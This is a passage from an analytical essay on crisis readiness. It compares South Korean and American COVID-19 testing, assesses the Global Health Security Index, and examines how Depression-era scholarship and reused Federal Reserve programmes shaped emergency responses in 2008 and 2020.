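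Any country can produce a bad batch of tests, so part of the difference between the two countries was luck. The bad batch did so much damage because American laboratories had no other test to use. Hospital laboratories may ordinarily develop tests for their own patients, but the emergency declaration that allowed the FDA to authorise CDC's test also required hospitals to get authorisation for their own tests. The FDA relaxed this rule on 29 February. South Korea had authorised a second company's test by 12 February, so a fault in the first would have delayed testing by days rather than weeks. By the end of the month South Korean laboratories had tested more than 80,000 people, while American laboratories had tested a few thousand at most.

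South Korea and the United States faced the same virus, and both had enough money to develop a test. Both countries' regulators also approved tests on less evidence than usual. The reforms after MERS are therefore a good explanation for much of South Korea's three-week lead, though South Korea also had a strong diagnostics industry, which the reforms did not create.

Like South Korea, Taiwan expanded testing quickly in 2020, having rebuilt its defences after SARS. But South Korea was chosen as an example because it succeeded, and a recent outbreak does not always lead to a fast response. Canada lost 44 people to SARS in 2003 and founded a national public health agency in response, yet its death rate in the first year of COVID-19 was many times South Korea's.

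### The Global Health Security Index

Comparing many countries avoids the problem of choosing examples. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers used published information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The questions covered outbreak prevention, detection and response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the country's general vulnerability. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and South Korea ninth with 70.2.

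Early researchers mostly did not find fewer deaths in countries with higher scores, as would be expected if the scores measured readiness and readiness saves lives. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compared countries' deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 with their ratings on the Index and on the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that outside experts carry out with national officials. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a useful score should have had a clearly negative correlation with deaths. The correlation was 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the evaluation, so the better-rated countries had, if anything, more deaths.

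The same researchers also tested speed directly, by counting the days until each country confirmed its first case. Neither rating predicted that number well. Countries with more travel from China found their first case sooner. This makes the measure a poor test of readiness, because no laboratory can find a case before an infected person arrives.

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reports that the Global Health Security Index failed most published tests. But the result depends heavily on when researchers count deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison for Britain and the major countries of the European Union. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores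 tended to have lower death rates, as the Index's designers would have expected.

Geography probably explains much of the change. The virus hit Italy, Spain, France and Britain in the spring of 2020, while much of Eastern Europe, where scores were generally lower, had its worst period later. Vaccines had also arrived by July 2021, and the countries with higher scores may have distributed them better. Goldschmidt's sample contains at most 28 countries, so a few of them could account for much of the change.

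### How age and reporting can reverse the result

Worldwide comparisons have two further problems. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. These countries also tend to count deaths more completely. Researchers can correct for poor counting by estimating excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the normal number for the period. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* uses *The Economist*'s estimates. On official figures, the United States and Brazil looked among the worst in the world, but by these estimates Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India all had more excess deaths per person than either.

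An invented example shows how these two problems can reverse a comparison. Country A has a high readiness score, and 20% of its people are over 65. A pandemic kills 1,000 of every 100,000 older people there and 20 of every 100,000 younger people. Country B has a low score, and only 5% of its people are over 65. Its response is worse, and people of every age are 50% more likely to die than in country A. Country A records 95% of its pandemic deaths and country B records 40%.

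| Deaths per 100,000 people | Country A (high score) | Country B (low score) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 205 | 41 |
| Actual | 216 | 104 |
| Actual, if 10% of people in each country were over 65 | 118 | 177 |

In the official figures, the country with the better response appears to have five times the death rate of the other. Counting unrecorded deaths reduces the ratio to about two to one, and adjusting for age reverses the difference. With 100 countries like A and 100 like B, a researcher using the official figures would find a strong link between greater readiness and higher death rates.

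In the real data the reversal is much smaller. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) compares countries at the same number of days after each one's first reported case and adjusts for income. The table shows how the death rate changed for each 10% increase in the Index. A ratio below 1 means countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

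| Death rate used | Days after first case | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 300 | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 300 | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected and adjusted for age | 300 | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Corrected and adjusted for age | 100 | 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.95 |

After both corrections, a 10% higher score goes with about 10% fewer deaths at 300 days, a result of borderline statistical significance. The link is stronger at 100 days, with 16% fewer deaths. That fits the idea that preparation matters most at the start, before unprepared countries have had time to catch up.

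The corrections could themselves create part of the link between readiness scores and deaths. Where a country does not register most deaths, researchers have to estimate the missing ones with a statistical model that uses other facts about the country. Some of those facts, such as the quality of its health system, may be related to its readiness score.

### Trust, and what the scores measure

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) was the largest early comparison, covering 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It used estimates of how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, rather than reported deaths, and adjusted for factors such as age. Neither the Index nor the Joint External Evaluation was meaningfully linked to either outcome. The age of the population alone accounted for about 47% of the variation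 between countries in the share of infected people who died.

Infections were more clearly linked to trust, and were lower in countries where more people told pollsters that they trusted their government or one another. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that the world might have had 13% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people. Both calculations assume that trust itself reduced infections, which a comparison of countries cannot establish. Trusting countries also tend to be less corrupt, and people with a competent government have good reason to trust it. It is still plausible that trust reduced infections, because a plan saves little time if people refuse to follow it, and before vaccines the main measures against COVID-19 required people to stay at home, isolate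 or name their contacts.

The *Lancet* result and the later one are less contradictory than they look. Bollyky and colleagues looked at infections and the fatality rate separately over 21 months, so an advantage in the first hundred days might not show in their totals. But even on the more favourable estimate, the Index explains little about individual countries. The average relationship at 300 days would predict a death rate in the United States 10% to 20% lower than South Korea's. By 15 November 2020, 300 days after both countries confirmed their first case, the United States had recorded about 245,000 deaths and South Korea fewer than 500. The American death rate per person was more than 50 times as high. Age and undercounting cannot account for a difference of that size between two rich countries with good records.

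The Index measures the laws, plans, laboratories and agencies that a country has on paper. Researchers working from published documents can see that a government has a pandemic strategy but not whether ministers will follow it. Hallett observes of Britain's ranking that the country was prepared only to carry out its flawed 2011 strategy. Measuring how a country uses its capacity would require something closer to an unannounced drill that times how long laboratories take to produce a result after a sample arrives. In October 2019 the United States scored 98.2 out of 100 for detecting and reporting disease, the highest mark of any country. Less than four months later, its public laboratories found that their new test kits did not work.

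## Great Depression scholarship and the Federal Reserve in 2008

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the financial panic of 2008, had begun publishing on the Great Depression 25 years earlier. A central bank can create the money it lends, so he needed no stockpile or factory, but he had to recognise that he was facing a panic and be willing to act. The Fed of the early 1930s had failed at both. The case is therefore a good test of what knowledge contributes to readiness, though it involves only one chairman and one crisis.

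### How economists explained the Depression

Between 1929 and 1933 the US money supply, which is mostly bank deposits, fell by about a third, and the number of banks fell by almost half. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that the loss of money was the main cause of the slump, rather than a symptom as most economists believed, and that the Fed could have prevented the loss.

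Money, prices and output fell together, so no one could tell from the figures alone which was driving the others. Friedman and Schwartz looked for occasions when monetary policy changed for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. *On Milton Friedman's Ninetieth Birthday* (Bernanke, 2002) reviews four of them. In one, in October 1931, investors were exchanging dollars for gold because Britain had just abandoned the gold standard, under which a country fixes its currency's value in gold. To keep gold in the country, the New York Fed raised its lending rate twice in a week. That month 522 banks closed, and output then fell faster.

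In April 1932, Congress pressed the Fed into buying large amounts of government bonds, which put money into the economy. Prices and production began to rise that summer. The Fed stopped buying after Congress adjourned in July, and by the end of the year the economy had relapsed. This is better evidence than the 1931 episode, because a slump already under way could have deepened even without a rate rise, but it was less likely to ease by coincidence just after the Fed loosened policy.

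Officials let banks fail partly because they thought the system would be healthier without the weak ones. Before Congress created the Fed in 1913, groups of large city banks had contained panics by suspending withdrawals and lending to sound members. In the 1930s they left this job to the Fed, which had the powers to do it but did not use them.

Research on other countries strengthened the monetary explanation. If money was the cause, countries on the gold standard should have suffered more than others, because they had to follow American policy and let their prices fall. In the 1980s, Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared ten major countries and found that those that left gold earlier recovered earlier. Bernanke and Harold James later found the same pattern in 24 countries.

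### Why bank failures made lending more expensive

In *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis*, Bernanke (1983) tried to fill a gap in Friedman and Schwartz's explanation. Banks know things about their borrowers that nobody else does. A bank that has lent to a shopkeeper for years can tell whether she is likely to repay, and when it fails, another lender has to learn this from scratch. Surviving banks also feared runs, so they made fewer loans and held safe assets they could sell quickly. Falling prices made debts harder to repay, which left borrowers with less collateral.

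All this raised what Bernanke called the cost of credit intermediation, the cost of getting money from savers to borrowers who will use it well. Households, farmers and small firms either paid more for credit or could not get it, so they bought less. Large companies had their own cash. In a survey covering 1933 to 1938, 30% of the smallest manufacturers that normally relied on banks said banks had refused or restricted their credit, compared with 3% of the largest.

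Bernanke tested the idea with monthly data from 1919 to 1941. He first estimated how well unexpected changes in the money supply or prices could explain industrial production. These equations reproduced no more than half of the fall in output between mid-1930 and March 1933. Adding the deposits of failing banks and the debts of failing businesses roughly halved the equations' mean squared error, a standard measure of how far their estimates were from actual output.

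The result assumes, as Bernanke acknowledged, that bank runs were not caused by expectations of a slump. If they were, bank failures would come before falls in output without causing them. He pointed out that several runs had other triggers, such as a scandal at a large New York bank and the collapse of a bank in Austria. Canada is harder to explain, because it had no significant bank failures and yet its output fell as much as America's. Bernanke later gave a partial answer by comparing 26 countries. Among countries with the same exchange-rate policy, output fell more in those with severe banking panics. Economists still disagree about how much of the Depression bank failures explain.

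### How a sound bank can fail

Also in 1983, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of how a run can destroy a bank with good investments. The numbers here come from Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007).

A hundred people deposit $1 each in a bank. The bank puts the money into projects that return $2 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank ends them after one. A quarter of the depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows in advance who they will be. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 who need money withdraw, the bank ends $32 worth of projects to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, which gives the remaining 75 people about $1.81 each.

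If more people withdraw, less is left for those who wait. When a share f of the depositors withdraws early,

payment to each person who waits = 2 × (1 − 1.28f) ÷ (1 − f)

| People who withdraw early | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

A depositor who expects 57 or more people to withdraw is better off taking $1.28 now. If everyone expects a run, each depositor acts sensibly by joining it, and the bank fails even though its projects were sound.

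A central bank can stop the run by lending. Suppose the 75 people who could have waited all demand their $1.28, a total of $96. If the central bank lends the $96, the bank can keep its 68 remaining projects, which will pay $136 a year later, more than enough to repay the loan. Depositors who know that such loans are available have little reason to run. But if the projects return less than about $1.41 each, the central bank loses money. The model assumes that the projects are good, so officials cannot use it to judge whether a particular bank's projects are good.

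A critique published by the Cato Institute argues that the model is based more on myth than on the history of American banking. It cites evidence that depositors in early 1933 feared a devaluation of the dollar and withdrew money from banks they thought were sound. This is a fair objection to using the model to explain 1933, but it matters less for 2008, when many financial firms were paying for long-term assets with money that lenders could withdraw at short notice.

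### What Japan added

Central banks usually fight a slump by cutting their short-term interest rate. The Bank of Japan had cut its rate almost to zero by 1999 without ending the country's stagnation, and Bernanke criticised the bank for doing too little. In 2004, by then a Fed governor, he published research with the Fed economists Vincent Reinhart and Brian Sack on what a central bank can still do when its rate is at zero. It can buy assets on a large scale, change the mix of securities it holds, or promise to keep rates low for longer.

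Gill (2014), in *Ben Bernanke*, compared this research with Bernanke's policies as chairman and found that the Fed had used all three methods. He also discussed the economist Laurence Ball's criticism that Bernanke gave up other advice he had offered Japan, such as setting targets for long-term interest rates and the exchange rate. Bernanke told Gill that Japan's situation differed from that of the United States because Japan's prices were falling, so the public believed its central bank wanted higher inflation.

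### From research to decisions

The crisis began in August 2007, when investors lost confidence in securities that depended on American mortgages. Chicago Booth Review's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* (2015) describes a run on asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that banks' financing vehicles issued to buy such securities. More than $400 billion left this market within six months.

Banks could borrow from the Fed at its discount window, a standing facility for short-term loans, but few did because they feared that borrowing would look like a sign of trouble. On 12 December 2007 the Fed announced that it would auction loans to banks. In an auction many banks borrow at once at a rate set by their bids, so no single bank looks desperate. Wiggins and Metrick (2016) report in *Lending and Credit Programs for Depository Institutions* that banks used the auctions immediately, although the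 Fed required the same collateral as at the discount window. The Fed eventually lent $3.8 trillion to 416 banks this way, counting each renewal as a new loan.

On the same day, the Fed opened swap lines that supplied dollars to the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank in exchange for euros and Swiss francs. Those central banks could then lend the dollars to banks in their own countries. Many foreign banks also borrowed directly from the Fed. Benmelech found in *An Empirical Analysis of the Fed's Term Auction Facility* that only two of the ten banks that pledged the most collateral in the auctions were American.

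In March 2008, Bear Stearns, an investment bank that relied heavily on overnight loans, lost its funding within days. The Fed lent $28.82 billion towards the purchase of its assets so that JPMorgan Chase would take over the firm (Congressional Research Service, 2008). On 16 March it also announced loans to other securities dealers, which began the next day. After Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, failed in September, investors stopped buying ordinary companies' commercial paper, and on 7 October the Fed announced that it would buy this paper. On 25 November it announced purchases of up to $600 billion of mortgage securities and the debt of the agencies that backed them. It more than doubled that programme in March 2009 and added government bonds.

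The table gives the closest forerunner of each measure and the evidence that connects them.

| Measure | Closest forerunner | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Loan auctions, December 2007 | Fed staff study of lending methods, 2002 | Similar design |
| Dollar swap lines, December 2007 | Fed swap lines of September 2001 | The Fed had used the same tool |
| Lending to dealers, March 2008 | Emergency lending law of 1932 | The Fed invoked the law |
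| Commercial paper purchases, October 2008 | Emergency lending law of 1932 | The Fed invoked the law |
| Asset purchases, November 2008 | Research on Japan, 2004 | Bernanke was one of the researchers |

Of the Fed's crisis measures, the asset purchases can most plausibly be credited to scholarship, because Ben Bernanke, the Fed chairman, had already discussed the method in print. The closest precedents for the other measures were practical or legal. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Instruments for Open Market and Discount Window Operations* (2002) came from a staff study group that was considering how the Fed would operate if the government paid off much of its debt, not preparing for a panic. Congress had passed the emergency lending law during the Depression, and the Fed had not lent under it since 1936.

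The bank-run model's close fit to the crisis does not show that anyone used it to design the response. Chicago Booth Review notes that Bernanke cited the model in August 2009, almost a year after Lehman failed, so the citation is evidence of how he explained the panic afterwards. He gave more credit to Walter Bagehot, who in 1873 advised central banks to lend freely in a panic, against good collateral and at a high rate. In *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit*, Bernanke (2018) wrote that the response owed much to 19th-century writers, especially Bagehot. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, similarly describes the Fed's crisis lending as a larger version of its traditional role.

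Gill finds that Bernanke's policies resembled his published research, but the comparison can't fully explain why. An economist who has published for decades will have discussed most of the options, so some resemblance is likely whatever he does in office. Gill also identifies two measures that Bernanke's published work did not include, one of which was paying banks interest on the reserves they keep at the Fed.

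The best-known link between the scholarship and the crisis is a remark Bernanke made in a 2002 speech at Friedman's birthday celebration. Speaking for the Fed, he told Friedman and Schwartz that they were right about the Depression and added, "thanks to you, we won't do it again." Field, in *The Interwar Housing Cycle in the Light of 2001-2012*, points out that their main complaint was that the Fed had failed to act, so Bernanke was promising action. The remark is good evidence of what he intended six years before the panic, but it cannot show that his intention changed what the Fed did in 2008 or made the response work.

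The Fed acted sooner in 2008 than in the Depression. After the first wave of bank failures in November 1930, it waited about 17 months before buying bonds on a large scale. In 2008 it announced large asset purchases 71 days after Lehman failed. Scholarship is only one possible reason for the difference. The Fed in 2008 also didn't have to defend the gold standard, and its chairman had more authority than anyone at the Fed had in 1930.

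### The crisis the scholars did not foresee

In May 2007 Bernanke said he expected no significant spillovers from risky mortgages to the rest of the economy. Bernanke (2009), in *Reflections on a Year of Crisis*, admitted that as late as August 2008 officials could not fully appreciate what was coming. On 16 September, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Fed's policy committee voted unanimously to leave its interest rate at 2%, then cut it three weeks later.

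In his 2018 paper, Bernanke replied that a bridge collapse is a reason to improve bridge design and inspection, not to rethink physics. He argued that economists already understood panics, but officials had not noticed that one could start outside ordinary banks. This is a reasonable defence of the research, though Bernanke was one of the officials responsible for financial oversight. Such knowledge is also limited as preparation, because a theory of runs is of little use until somebody finds out which firms are vulnerable to one.

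Bernanke was more critical of the forecasts. His research had inclined him to think that the panic could badly damage the economy, but he wrote that there was little usable quantitative analysis to support this concern. The Fed's forecasts underestimated the rise in unemployment in 2009, even in scenarios meant to represent extreme financial stress. Most other forecasters also underestimated it. Officials had learned of the danger from historical research, but that research did not show how large their response should be.

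### Lehman Brothers

Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 is the most serious objection to the claim that the Fed had learned from the 1930s. The Fed, led by a scholar of bank failures, let a firm with more than $600 billion in assets collapse. The next day a money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth less than the promised dollar, and investors rushed to withdraw their money from similar funds.

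Bernanke and other officials said they had no legal way to save Lehman because the law required adequate security for an emergency loan, and they judged that the firm did not have enough. Ball later studied the records and argued that Lehman had enough collateral for a loan that would have kept it open for some time, and that officials had not seriously examined the question before deciding. The Fed's rescue of the insurer American International Group (AIG) a day after Lehman failed makes the official account harder to accept, although AIG could offer its profitable insurance businesses as security.

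In terms of the bank-run example, they were arguing about whether Lehman's projects would return more or less than $1.41. Decades of research on panics had made that question familiar, but officials had only a weekend to answer it for a very complicated firm. Detailed plans for closing large investment banks might have helped more than another theory of runs.

### Did the lessons of the 1930s mislead the Fed?

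Eichengreen, who had helped to establish the importance of the gold standard, argued in *Hall of Mirrors* (2015) that the memory of the Depression made policymakers determined to prevent a repeat, and that they largely succeeded. But the memory also misled them. Because bank failures had done so much damage in the 1930s, regulators concentrated on ordinary banks and paid too little attention to securities dealers, money market funds and other lenders that were vulnerable to runs. In his view, the success in preventing another Depression also weakened support for thorough financial reform and encouraged governments to end their spending programmes too soon.

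The point about ordinary banks is persuasive for the years before the crisis, and Bernanke's own account supports it. It applies less well to the crisis itself, because the Fed was lending to securities dealers six months before Lehman failed. Eichengreen's point about reform is harder to test, as nobody knows what legislators would have done after a worse crisis.

In October 2008, during the panic, Anna Schwartz told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Fed was fighting the last war. She argued that it was treating the crisis as a shortage of cash, when the real trouble was that lenders could not tell which firms were solvent. Government policy was already starting to address solvency. Congress had approved a $700 billion rescue fund that month, and the Treasury was beginning to use it to strengthen banks' capital. But the Fed had been lending for more than a year by then, and knowledge of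 the 1930s may have made officials slower to see that lending would not be enough.

Other critics thought Bernanke had learned too narrow a lesson. Dollars & Sense's *Bernanke's Bad Teachers* accused him of following Friedman and Schwartz into almost unlimited aid for banks while neglecting workers and homeowners. Bernanke's 2018 paper offers evidence against this view. He used daily financial data to measure separate parts of the crisis, including the loss of confidence in mortgages and the run on short-term funding. He then checked how well each part predicted employment, spending and other monthly figures from 2006 to 2012. The measures of panic predicted them far better than the housing measures did. This supports the decision to stop the panic first, but Bernanke was judging his own policies. Investors may also have panicked because they saw a recession coming, the same difficulty he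 had faced in 1983.

Central bankers in Europe had access to the same books. The European Central Bank acted faster than the Fed at first, lending about €95 billion to banks on 9 August 2007. But it raised its interest rate in July 2008, after the Fed had cut its own from 5.25% to 2%. The Bank of England, whose governor Mervyn King was also a distinguished academic economist, warned in September 2007 that emergency lending could reward reckless banks. Two days later, depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender.

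The central banks' legal duties explain part of the difference. The European Central Bank has to put stable prices first, whereas the Fed has to pursue high employment as well. American companies also borrow more from markets and less from banks, so the Fed had more reason to support those markets. Another possible reason is that research helps most when the person in charge has done it. If so, this kind of readiness is fragile, because the Fed had no rule requiring its chairman to know about the 1930s. Friedman and Schwartz made a similar argument about the Depression, blaming some of the Fed's errors on the death in 1928 of Benjamin Strong, its most capable leader.

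### Diagnosis without finished tools

In *Ben Bernanke* (2025), a tribute to the former Fed chairman, San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly credits his years of research with helping him recognise the danger. She also acknowledges that the extraordinary measures he took were largely untested. The research gave him a diagnosis and a reason to act despite the criticism he expected, but Fed staff had to build most of the programmes during the crisis.

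The Fed announced its loan auctions 125 days after the crisis began in August 2007, even though its staff had studied new lending methods five years earlier. It took 20 days to start buying commercial paper after announcing that programme, because it had to set up a company to hold the paper and settle the terms. But it could lend to securities dealers within days of Bear Stearns losing its funding, because it already had the legal power and traded with those dealers every day. Scholarship probably shortened the time the Fed took to decide what to do, though nobody has measured by how much. The time it took to carry out those decisions depended on laws, staff and working arrangements, and by 2020 the Fed could reuse its 2008 programmes.

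## Reusing emergency lending programmes in 2020

An emergency lending facility is a central bank programme that lends to, or buys assets from, institutions that have lost private funding in a panic. Between 17 March and 9 April 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the economy, the Federal Reserve announced nine of them. Four revived programmes from 2008, and five were new. Because the same officials launched all nine within a few weeks, comparing the two groups holds leadership and market conditions roughly constant. It does not control for differences between the programmes' borrowers.

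### What a facility needs before it can lend

All nine programmes relied on Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, an emergency lending provision added in 1932. To use it, the Fed's board must find that circumstances are "unusual and exigent", and it normally needs the votes of five governors. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Treasury secretary must also approve each programme, and it must be open to a broad group of borrowers, so the Fed can no longer create one to save a single firm.

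Most of the remaining work is practical. Boyarchenko, Crump and colleagues (2022), economists and market staff at the New York Fed, describe it for the 2020 facility that bought commercial paper, or companies' short-term debt. Officials had to decide who could sell to the facility (highly rated US issuers), what maturity of paper it would buy (three months) and at what price. They set up a company, CP Funding Facility II LLC, to buy the paper with money borrowed from the New York Fed, and the Treasury put in $10 billion to absorb losses. The investment manager PIMCO handled the trades, and the custodian bank State Street held the paper. Issuers also had to register, and the Structured Finance Association (2020) reported that registration opened on 6 April, 20 days after the announcement and eight days before the first purchase.

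Some facilities can skip much of the setup work. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil* (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two usual designs. In one, a single Reserve Bank creates a company that makes a few large transactions, mostly with nonbank borrowers. In the other, all twelve Reserve Banks lend to banks, often through the systems they already run for the discount window.

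### How long each programme took

The table gives the lags in days. For 2007–09, the first lag starts on 9 August 2007, when the financial crisis began. For 2020, it starts on 2 March, because Boyarchenko and colleagues date the jump in commercial paper rates to the beginning of that month. The announcement and opening dates come from the Fed, and a programme counts as open from the day it first lent money, bought assets or took applications.

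| Programme | Stress to announcement, 2007–09 | Stress to announcement, 2020 | Announcement to opening, 2008–09 | Announcement to opening, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revived** | | | | |
| Loans to securities dealers | 220 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Support for money market funds | 407 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Commercial paper | 425 | 15 | 20 | 28 |
| Asset-backed securities | 474 | 21 | 112 | 86 |
| **New** | | | | |
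| Corporate bonds already on the market | – | 21 | – | 50 |
| Newly issued corporate bonds | – | 21 | – | 98 |
| Paycheck Protection lending | – | 35 | – | 10 |
| Municipal debt | – | 38 | – | 47 |
| Main Street loans to mid-sized firms | – | 38 | – | 88 |

The Fed announced the revived programmes months sooner than it had announced the originals, but three of the four then took slightly longer to open. Only the facility for asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by bundles of car loans, student loans and similar debts, opened faster after its announcement than it had the first time. On these figures, the Fed saved nearly all the time by deciding sooner.

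The size of that gain depends heavily on where the count starts. Counting from August 2007 makes the Fed's response in 2008 look slower, because that crisis built up slowly and the one in 2020 did not. If the count for 2008 starts with the nearest collapse (the run on Bear Stearns for the dealer loans, the failure of Lehman Brothers for the rest), the lags to announcement shrink to 6, 4, 22 and 71 days. On that count, the commercial paper facility took 42 days from shock to first purchase in 2008 and 43 in 2020. Under either starting date, the Fed launched each of these programmes during or after the collapse of a large firm in 2008, and before any large firm had collapsed in 2020.

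Having a finished programme to reuse does not fully explain the quicker decisions either. The Fed announced the two corporate bond facilities, which had no forerunner in 2008, on the same day as the revived facility for asset-backed securities. For these bond facilities, officials reused the general idea that the Fed could support a market directly by lending to it or buying from it. Two of the later programmes, for municipal debt and Main Street loans, waited for money that Congress approved on 27 March. The Paycheck Protection facility could not have come much earlier, because it financed banks' loans under a small-business programme that the same law created.

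### Why the revived programmes did not open sooner

Boyarchenko and colleagues write that it was "much easier to revive a prior facility than to build one from scratch". They were well placed to know because they worked at the bank that revived the facility, but they do not estimate the time saved. The revived facility also took eight days longer to open than the original.

One likely reason is that the Fed had kept only the paperwork. According to *CPFF Transaction Data*, the company behind the 2008 commercial paper facility dissolved on 30 August 2010. In 2020 the New York Fed could copy its old legal, trading and custody documents, but it still had to form a company, sign contracts with its agents and register issuers. It also had to agree the terms of the Treasury's investment, a step not needed in 2008.

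The Fed was still changing the terms after it announced the facility. It first set the price at 2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, which matched the full price of 2008. Six days later it cut this to 1.1 points and let states and cities sell their paper too. The law firm Chapman and Cutler sent its clients one alert about the facility, a second about the amendments, and a third titled *Federal Reserve Bank of New York Announces April 14, 2020, Start Date* (2020). A known template may even lengthen the delay between announcing a programme and starting it, because officials can announce it before they have worked out the details.

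A facility's structure predicts its opening time much better than its age does. The 2020 programmes that lent directly opened in 3, 5 and 10 days, while those that lent through a new company took between 28 and 98 days. In 2008–09, direct programmes opened in 1 and 3 days, and those that used a new company took 20 and 112. The dealer programme could start almost at once because it used the systems and standard contracts of the banks that already settled the dealers' trades.

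This explains why some new programmes opened faster than revived ones. Paycheck Protection lending was new, yet it opened faster than the revived commercial paper facility. The Fed was lending to banks it already dealt with, against small-business loans that the government guaranteed, so it had no borrowers to assess and no company to form. The revived facility for asset-backed securities took longer to open than two new company-based programmes, those for municipal debt and existing corporate bonds. Reuse still seems to help a little within each type, since the two fastest direct-lending programmes and the fastest company-based one were all revivals, but with nine programmes this evidence is only suggestive.

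The Fed's Main Street lending programme rested on a 1932 law. Sastry (2018) concluded from the legislative history that Congress had meant this law to let the Fed lend directly to ordinary businesses in an emergency. But the Fed had no working arrangements for assessing thousands of mid-sized firms, so it asked banks to make the loans and bought 95% of each one. It changed the terms twice before opening the programme and ended up with about $17.5 billion of loans out of a possible $600 billion.

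A programme's opening date matters less in finance than in vaccine production, because an announcement can encourage lending before the programme opens. If lenders believe that a company will be able to sell its debt to the Fed next month, they have less reason to refuse it money today. Between the announcement on 17 March and the first purchase on 14 April, the extra interest that top-rated non-financial companies paid on one-week paper fell from 1.17 percentage points to 0.11. The extra interest on three-month paper kept rising until 1 April, when it reached 3.22 points, and was still 1.25 points when purchases began. The facility never held more than $4.3 billion of paper, compared with almost $350 billion in 2008.

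Boyarchenko and colleagues interpret the low use as a sign of success. That is plausible, but the Fed was cutting interest rates and launching other programmes in the same days, and they concede that the effects are hard to separate. Investors may also have trusted the announcement more because they had seen the same facility work in 2008. If so, the earlier programme saved time in a way the table does not show.

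### Where the Fed kept what it had learned

Columbia Business School's *The Financial System Will Survive, Says Ben Bernanke* (2016) quotes Bernanke, by then retired from the Fed, as saying that many of the crisis tools "likely will go back on the shelf". The Federal Reserve Bank of New York already stored some of the material for emergency lending. Its *Doomsday Book* (2006) is a collection of emergency contracts, draft resolutions and legal opinions that the bank's lawyers have maintained since the early 1990s. They kept copies on paper and on disc in case the power or the network failed, although the introduction notes that users would still need working computers and printers.

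The book's contents range from loan agreements with the names left blank to a proclamation closing New York's banks, first drafted during a power failure in 1990. Some legal opinions cover only whether the bank may do something, so that nobody has to research the question over a weekend. The lawyers describe the book as "intended to save time, when time is a very scarce resource", and warn that it offers no ready-made solution and that most agreements will need changes.

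The 2012 edition added the contracts from 2008–09, including those for commercial paper, dealer loans and asset-backed securities. The editors also noted an error in the contract for the weekend loan that kept Bear Stearns from failing, where one paragraph named the New York Fed instead of JPMorgan Chase, and they included a corrected version for future use. Another note explains that the loan gave JPMorgan the right to hand over the collateral instead of defaulting because a default could have triggered clauses in its other contracts.

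The book also shows how quickly such material goes out of date. By 2012 the editors considered most of the older opinions on emergency lending obsolete, because the events of 2008 and the Dodd-Frank Act had changed the law. They had no papers for the 2008 money market programme, which the Boston Fed had run. This gap did little harm in 2020, when the Boston Fed ran the successor programme and opened it within five days.

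Nobody outside the Fed can check how much the Doomsday Book helped in 2020. Kuvvet, a finance professor, says the Fed fought to keep it sealed during a lawsuit over the rescue of AIG. The New York Fed gave him 122 pages of it in 2022 but withheld the opinions themselves. Notes on the Crises' *The New York Federal Reserve's "Doomsday Book" Has Been (Partially) Revealed* compares the released pages to an annotated bibliography. The newest edition in the release dates from eight years before the pandemic.

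Experienced staff were probably at least as important. Lorie Logan, who managed the Fed's market operations in March 2020, had worked at the New York Fed since 1999. The chairman, Jerome Powell, was a lawyer by training who joined the Fed's board in 2012, so he had neither studied the Depression as a scholar nor served at the Fed in 2008. The Fed still acted early, which suggests that by 2020 the institution knew how to respond without a chairman like Bernanke.

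Yale University keeps a public counterpart to the Doomsday Book. NJIT's *Yale Program On Financial Stability Analyzes Sources And Consequences Great Recession* describes a programme founded in 2013 under the economist Andrew Metrick to preserve knowledge about financial crises and prepare for the next one. Since 2017 its main work has been the New Bagehot Project, which breaks past interventions down into design decisions, such as who could borrow and against what collateral. *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2021) presents a related database, built with matching categories, that goes back to the Middle Ages.

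When the pandemic struck, the research blog beSpacific reported that the Yale team was offering officials its case summaries, an archive of the original contracts and a running list of new measures. The team also began the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Market Liquidity Programs*, a table of programmes from both crises with notes on features that policymakers should consider when designing a new one. Even a finance ministry with no institutional memory of its own can use an open catalogue. It is not known how many officials did so in 2020.

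### Money, blame and the last crisis

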